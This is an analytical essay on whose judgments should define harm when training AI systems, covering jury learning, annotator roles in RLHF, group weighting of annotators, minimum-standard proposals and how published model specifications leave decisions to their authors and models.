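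Jury learning could not accurately be described as having every feature that made lay juries popular. A designer can make the modeled jury representative, give it thirty members and model only annotators who have passed a test. But the people being modeled neither see the comment nor discuss it. Going by the survey, the lack of discussion might lower the jury's rating by only about 0.16 points, but people might mind much more that no actual jurors take part.

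Martel and colleagues suggest that expert or lay panels could set the standards for training and evaluating algorithms, which might give the algorithms some of the panels' legitimacy. Some participants' answers in Pan and colleagues' study support this idea. A quarter of the people who trusted the algorithm most did so on condition that its makers had built it fairly and impartially, and a few wanted oversight or an appeal to humans. But publishing a jury's composition may remind users of the jurors' own views, which worried many participants.

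The ranking of deciders may also change with the subject. A doctor's knowledge is clearly relevant to a false medical claim, but the people who best understand a coded insult may be members of the group it targets. The public might regard them as experts or as an interested party. Pan and colleagues included hate speech, but they used only three posts per category, which is too few to settle this.

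Agreement with a verdict is important to whether users accept it, which limits what any jury composition can achieve. The moderators' juries changed some verdicts, and each change would please some users and disappoint others. Pan and colleagues expect a platform that gains goodwill among some users to lose it among others.

### Testing the weights themselves

Martel and colleagues' comparison of platform users with a nationally representative pool suggests that people like proportional representation, but it doesn't show whether they would accept giving a small group extra seats, which makes a jury less proportional. People who prefer a representative jury might object to one that is half Black or half LGBTQ+, even for comments about those groups.

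*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* describes an experiment with 597 people that tested how information about the racial diversity of an AI system's training data, and of the people who labeled it, affected trust in the system. The researchers also asked whether this information could lead users to overlook racially biased performance. But a system with diverse labelers can still follow the majority among them.

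Gordon and colleagues measured acceptance of a jury-based classifier among participants who had composed juries themselves. People may accept a jury composition they chose more readily than one a platform imposed.

In a direct test, researchers could tell participants that a program removed a comment based on its predictions of how twelve people would rate it. They would randomly vary how many of the twelve belong to the group the comment targets, and ask participants to suppose that they disagree with the removal. They would need to report participants' ratings separately for members of that group and for everyone else.

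### Whose acceptance the average measures

Reporting each group's ratings separately matters because a survey average, like a jury, gives some groups more influence than others, in this case according to their share of respondents. Suppose nine tenths of the public rate a decider 5 out of 7, and the remaining tenth, the group that most abuse targets, rate it 1. The average is 4.6, higher than for any decider in Martel and colleagues' table, although the people the decider is supposed to protect reject it. If a platform used such a survey to choose its group weights, the majority would decide how much influence the minority gets.

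Even if every group accepted a decider, that would not show it is entitled to its power. Participants rate a description, so they would rate a packed jury that looks balanced as highly as a fairly chosen one. Low acceptance doesn't prove that a decider lacks that entitlement either, since people may dislike it for protecting an unpopular minority.

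## What could give annotators' judgments their force

Surveys can show whom people accept as decision-makers, but not why a designer who disagrees with annotators should follow them anyway. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators might have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind most chat assistants.

- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide.
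- **Evidence:** annotators' answers are evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a response would hurt someone, or about what a community thinks.
- **Authority:** annotators have some right to decide, as representatives of the public.

The roles have different implications when designers consider a response harmless and annotators call it harmful. If the annotators' role is extension, they have made a mistake, and the designers can correct the label. If it is evidence, the designers have a reason to change their minds, although better evidence could outweigh it. If it is authority, the designers have a reason to change the system even if they remain convinced the annotators are wrong.

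### What each role requires

Coyne works out what the roles imply for running an annotation project. The entries on weights go partly beyond his argument, since he says only that the evidence and authority roles may justify weighting by group and that the extension role probably doesn't.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about community standards | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
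| Whom to recruit | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge or experience | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample of the public |
| What to ask | Which response fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this harmful? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
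| How to check | Compare answers with the designers' labels | See whether annotators agree | See whether the sample matches the community | See whether the selection was fair |
| Group weights | No reason for them | Only if a group judges more accurately | Only to make the sample match the community | Proportional by default, with a further argument needed for more |

Agreement among annotators is a sensible check when the question has one right answer, but a poor one when the annotators are a representative sample, whose members should disagree if the public does.

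Coyne places Ouyang and colleagues' work at OpenAI under extension, because the company selected contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers. He places Bai and colleagues' work at Anthropic under evidence, because the company let a varied crowd interpret "harmful" for itself. He places jury learning under authority, because Gordon and colleagues ask who should decide.

Coyne's last classification is doubtful by his own standard. He thinks annotators gain authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public, and probably only if the designers also agree to be bound by their judgments. In jury learning, a practitioner picks the jury's composition and can change it after seeing the verdicts. Such a jury carries out the practitioner's view of whose opinions matter, which is closer to extension. It would come closer to authority if somebody else chose the composition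 and the practitioner had to accept the results.

Some roles can be combined. Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's view that people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. But extension and authority contradict each other. A company that drops annotators for disagreeing with its staff can't legitimately present the rest as the public's representatives. If it does, it appears to hand over responsibility for harm while keeping control, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

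A less obvious problem is that vague instructions can lead annotators to answer different questions. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One contractor might apply company policy, another a personal standard, and a third the standard of most users. Coyne suspects that such differences partly explain why agreement among annotators is often low.

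### One joke under each role

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for a joke about a minority, and the assistant's joke relies on an old stereotype. A company shows the joke to 100 annotators who match the population. Fifteen of the 20 who belong to the minority call it harmful, as do 15 of the other 80.

Under extension, the label depends on the company's guidelines. If they allow mild jokes about any group and the designers consider this one mild, the 30 objectors have misapplied the guidelines and the label is "not harmful". The designers might notice how many objectors belong to the minority and rewrite the guidelines, but they are not obliged to.

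If the designers want evidence about whether the joke would hurt members of the minority, those members' answers are worth more, because they can report their own reactions. Fifteen out of 20 suggests it would. The designers should also consider evidence that no annotator can supply, such as whether jokes like this encourage harassment.

If annotators' judgments are used as evidence about community standards, the result is a percentage. The joke offends 30% of the public and 75% of the minority, and both figures are correct. Coyne treats judgments of offensiveness as this kind of evidence, so deciding whose judgment counts means deciding which community sets the standard.

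Annotators with authority would have to answer a different question, whether the assistant should be able to tell the joke. People can find something harmful and still want to allow it, as some of Kumar and colleagues' annotators did. If everyone votes in line with their rating, the joke is allowed by 70 to 30. That vote gives designers a reason to allow the joke even if they find it cruel.

### Splitting the question

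Coyne advises designers to split annotation into separate dimensions, each with suitable annotators and instructions, instead of collecting one overall judgment. His examples have close parallels in the joke case.

| Dimension | Coyne's example | Annotators' role | The question for the joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence | Does the tone suit the product? |
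| Factual accuracy | Is this advice about a medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | Does the joke repeat a false claim about the group? |
| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about community standards | Do people find the joke offensive? |
| Political controversy | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | Should an assistant tell jokes about minorities at all? |

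The election example shows that a model's answer can depend on whether its designer treats a question as one of factual accuracy or one for the public to decide. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the public should decide whether the model states it. A representative panel could then vote to have the model withhold a true answer. Anyone who thinks withholding it does harm will want to treat the case as one of factual accuracy.

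Splitting also leaves open how much each dimension should count in the final reward. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, and that designers can also ask which of the three roles should set the weights. This answers people who prefer one combined judgment. But a company that sets the weights itself can let the public decide what is offensive and then give offensiveness almost no influence on training.

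### Four rules for weighting annotators

**One person, one vote** gives every annotator the same influence. It treats annotators as equals and doesn't require the designer to judge who is wiser or more deserving. Coyne notes that majority rule is often thought to give outvoted people a reason to comply, especially when they will win other votes. A majority can also be more accurate than an individual. If eleven people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 75% of the time.

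Both advantages can disappear when a minority is the target. If each person is right only 40% of the time, as outsiders might be about a coded insult, a majority vote of eleven is right 25% of the time. The same minority may also lose every vote on such insults, so it can't count on winning later. Equal votes among annotators also don't give equal influence to the people who live with the system, because most of them were never hired as annotators.

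**Weights in proportion to population** correct for imbalances in who was hired. About 8% of the workers who answered Anthropic's early survey were Black. To raise their influence to 15%, roughly the Black share of the US population in Chen and Lee's study, each Black worker would need about twice the weight of any other worker. This rule fits both the authority role and the task of estimating community standards. According to Coyne, an unelected pool can claim authority only by being random and representative.

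But the designer has to choose which population to sample, and a sample of Americans represents few of an assistant's users in other countries. The designer also has to choose which traits to match, since no sample can match the public on all of them. Proportional weights still let a majority outvote a small group, as happened in Chen and Lee's simulation.

**More weight for those affected** rests on the argument from stake, that people should have a say in what happens to them. The difficulty is deciding how much weight this justifies. If each minority member's vote on the joke counts *w* times, the joke is harmful when

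15*w* + 15 > 5*w* + 65

or when *w* is greater than 5. The argument supports a weight above 1, but it doesn't say whether the right number is 2 or 6, and the verdict depends on that. People who are affected are also interested parties.

**More weight for those who know more** has the clearest mathematical case. Suppose three people judge independently, one of them right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than following the best judge alone. In general, the vote is most accurate when each person's weight is proportional to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is their probability of being right. This gives the best judge a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.41 each.

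Calculating these weights requires an answer key. For a medication dose, researchers can get one from clinical evidence. For an insult, the key is usually somebody's ratings, such as the target group's in Suvarna and colleagues' study, so whoever picks the raters has already decided who knows more. A person's knowledge gives designers a reason to believe them, which on Coyne's account is different from giving them a right to decide.

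### The objection to weighting by identity

Designers who give more weight to affected or knowledgeable people usually assign it by group, which is open to the objection that it treats individuals unequally. If two annotators understand a joke equally well and object to it for the same reasons, but one counts six times as much because of ancestry, the designer has treated them unequally for a trait neither chose. In jury selection, a lawyer who struck a juror on the theory that people of the juror's race vote a certain way would violate *Batson v. Kentucky*.

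The objection is also political, because someone has to choose which groups get extra weight. In Kumar and colleagues' data, LGBTQ+ annotators and very religious annotators were both more likely than others to call a comment toxic. A designer who gives extra weight to the first group but not the second needs a reason, and it will probably rest on a view about which groups society has wronged. That view may be right, but it is political, and the classifier will apply it to users who reject it.

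Defenders of weighting reply that leaving a pool unweighted is also a choice. In OpenAI's early pool, for example, the online labor market in effect determined how much weight each country's annotators received. This shows that an unweighted pool isn't neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular weights. A critic can accept that some choice is unavoidable and weight groups by their share of the population, because that doesn't require ranking groups by how much weight they deserve.

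Matching each group's influence to its share of the population also requires unequal weights, such as the factor of two in Anthropic's pool. Anyone who rejects every weight based on identity must also reject the weighting of opinion polls, which corrects for who answered. The objection is more convincing when a group gets more influence than its share of the population. A designer can defend that extra influence when the decision is about the group, as with extra seats for women on juries that judge comments about women, but it would be much harder to defend if it applied to every subject.

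### If no vote settles what is harmful

All four rules define harm by counting people's judgments. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that developers should not align AI with aggregated preferences, however fairly collected. They cite estimates that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and that 67 countries criminalize consensual sex between people of the same sex. A system that faithfully represented opinion would have to accommodate such views where they dominate. Developers who refuse are already overriding people's preferences, and Kazeev and Phan want them to do so openly.

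They propose minimum standards that local preferences cannot lower. The system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and it must stay accurate, honest and lawful while doing so. Each requirement can be tested by something other than popularity. For example, accuracy depends on the facts and competence on results. Beyond these minimum standards, they want systems to adapt to local conventions and to legitimate differences over values, such as individualism versus collectivism.

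The argument is convincing about facts, since a vote cannot make a wrong dose safe, but it helps much less with the joke. The joke is legal to tell in many places, it need not assert anything false, and a competent assistant could make it funny. Disagreement about it therefore seems to be one of the legitimate differences on which Kazeev and Phan themselves want a range of views.

Lawfulness doesn't reliably rule out their own examples either. They report that more than 130 jurisdictions allow parents to hit their children. They could appeal to competence, because physical punishment has bad results for children, but then somebody has to decide that those results matter more than what the parent wants. They also say that safety boundaries against "lawful-but-harmful outputs" remain in place, but they don't explain who draws them. So the floor depends on a definition of harm that they don't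 give.

Huang and colleagues argue that developers should not be the only people who decide how language models behave, because the models affect the wider public. In its *Collective alignment* study, OpenAI likewise said that no single person or institution should define ideal behavior for everyone. Advocates of public input can admit that majorities are sometimes badly wrong, but point out that companies are sometimes wrong too and that the public can't vote a company's policy team out of office.

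Kazeev and Phan answer that a fair process can still produce bad norms. They add that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever annotators a company happened to have the budget to hire. The second point is a good criticism of existing annotator pools, but it is equally a reason to recruit better ones. They also reject a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to have everyone with a stake negotiate the standards, because the negotiators might agree on norms that violate the floor.

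The two sides are closer than this suggests, since both accept public input within limits. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor and let affected communities challenge it. Coyne would let annotators with authority choose only among reasonable views of what is harmful. They still differ over whether the public's decision can bind a developer who disagrees with it.

### What published principles leave to outsiders

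In current practice, the laboratory's judgment comes first. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announces a revised Model Spec with five core values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. In Coyne's terms, this arrangement is mainly extension.

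OpenAI asks models to practice a value it calls care by attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. This is one way for outside judgments to count, because the model can treat a community's standards as evidence. But the instruction doesn't settle whether the public's norms or the minority's are relevant to the joke.

People inside a conversation have more influence than people outside it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. If a user asks for a roast, the model should generally provide one despite its default against abuse, so users decide what counts as harm to themselves. A joke about a minority mainly affects people outside the conversation, who can't instruct the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates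 Its Model Spec*, found this order of authority essentially unchanged in the October revision.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to users and others. Coyne thinks a company's reputation gives it a fairly strong claim to decide matters of style and some claim to decide other matters. But the jokes that embarrass a company are not always the ones that hurt a minority most.

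Outsiders can propose changes, but OpenAI's staff decide which to adopt. In *Collective alignment*, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt proposals about rules that stood higher in the order of authority, so the public has least influence over the firmest rules. The company pointed out that participants had judged responses without weighing wider effects, for example judging erotica without considering children's safety. That is a good reason not to treat their rankings as binding, and also a reason to give a future panel the missing information and time to discuss it.

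Written rules do give critics something specific to dispute. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people couldn't debate where the limits lie, and the model would end up setting them.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. That emphasis presumably leaves more of the judgment about a particular joke to the model. Some outside judgments are in the constitution because Anthropic chose to use them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites the 2023 version as an example of researchers drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Anthropic later added a principle on disability from its public vote.

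Even a detailed document leaves many decisions to whoever applies it. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured this discretion using 21 principles used to seed the public vote on Claude's rules. They took pairs of responses from two safety datasets and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which response fitted each principle better. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different responses.

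In Anthropic's harmlessness data, human annotators chose against the principles in 28.9% of cases where at least one principle favored a response and none favored the other. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which is too harsh because the annotators had not worked from these principles, and GPT-4o may have misread some of them when judging which response they favored. The figure shows how much one model's reading of a list of principles can differ from people's judgments of harm.

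The study also tested whether annotators' priorities reach the finished model. The researchers ranked the principles by how often each prevailed when principles conflicted, then counted the pairs of principles that people and models ranked in opposite order. On Anthropic's data, two reward models trained on people's choices reversed 14% and 21% of the pairs. The language models trained with those reward models reversed 71% and 44%, no better than the 69% and 39% they had reversed before training.

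A laboratory could keep its own document and still give outsiders some binding power by letting a representative panel decide cases where the document's principles conflict. The laboratory would then have to check that the finished model follows the panel's decisions, because a reward model that has learned them does not guarantee this.
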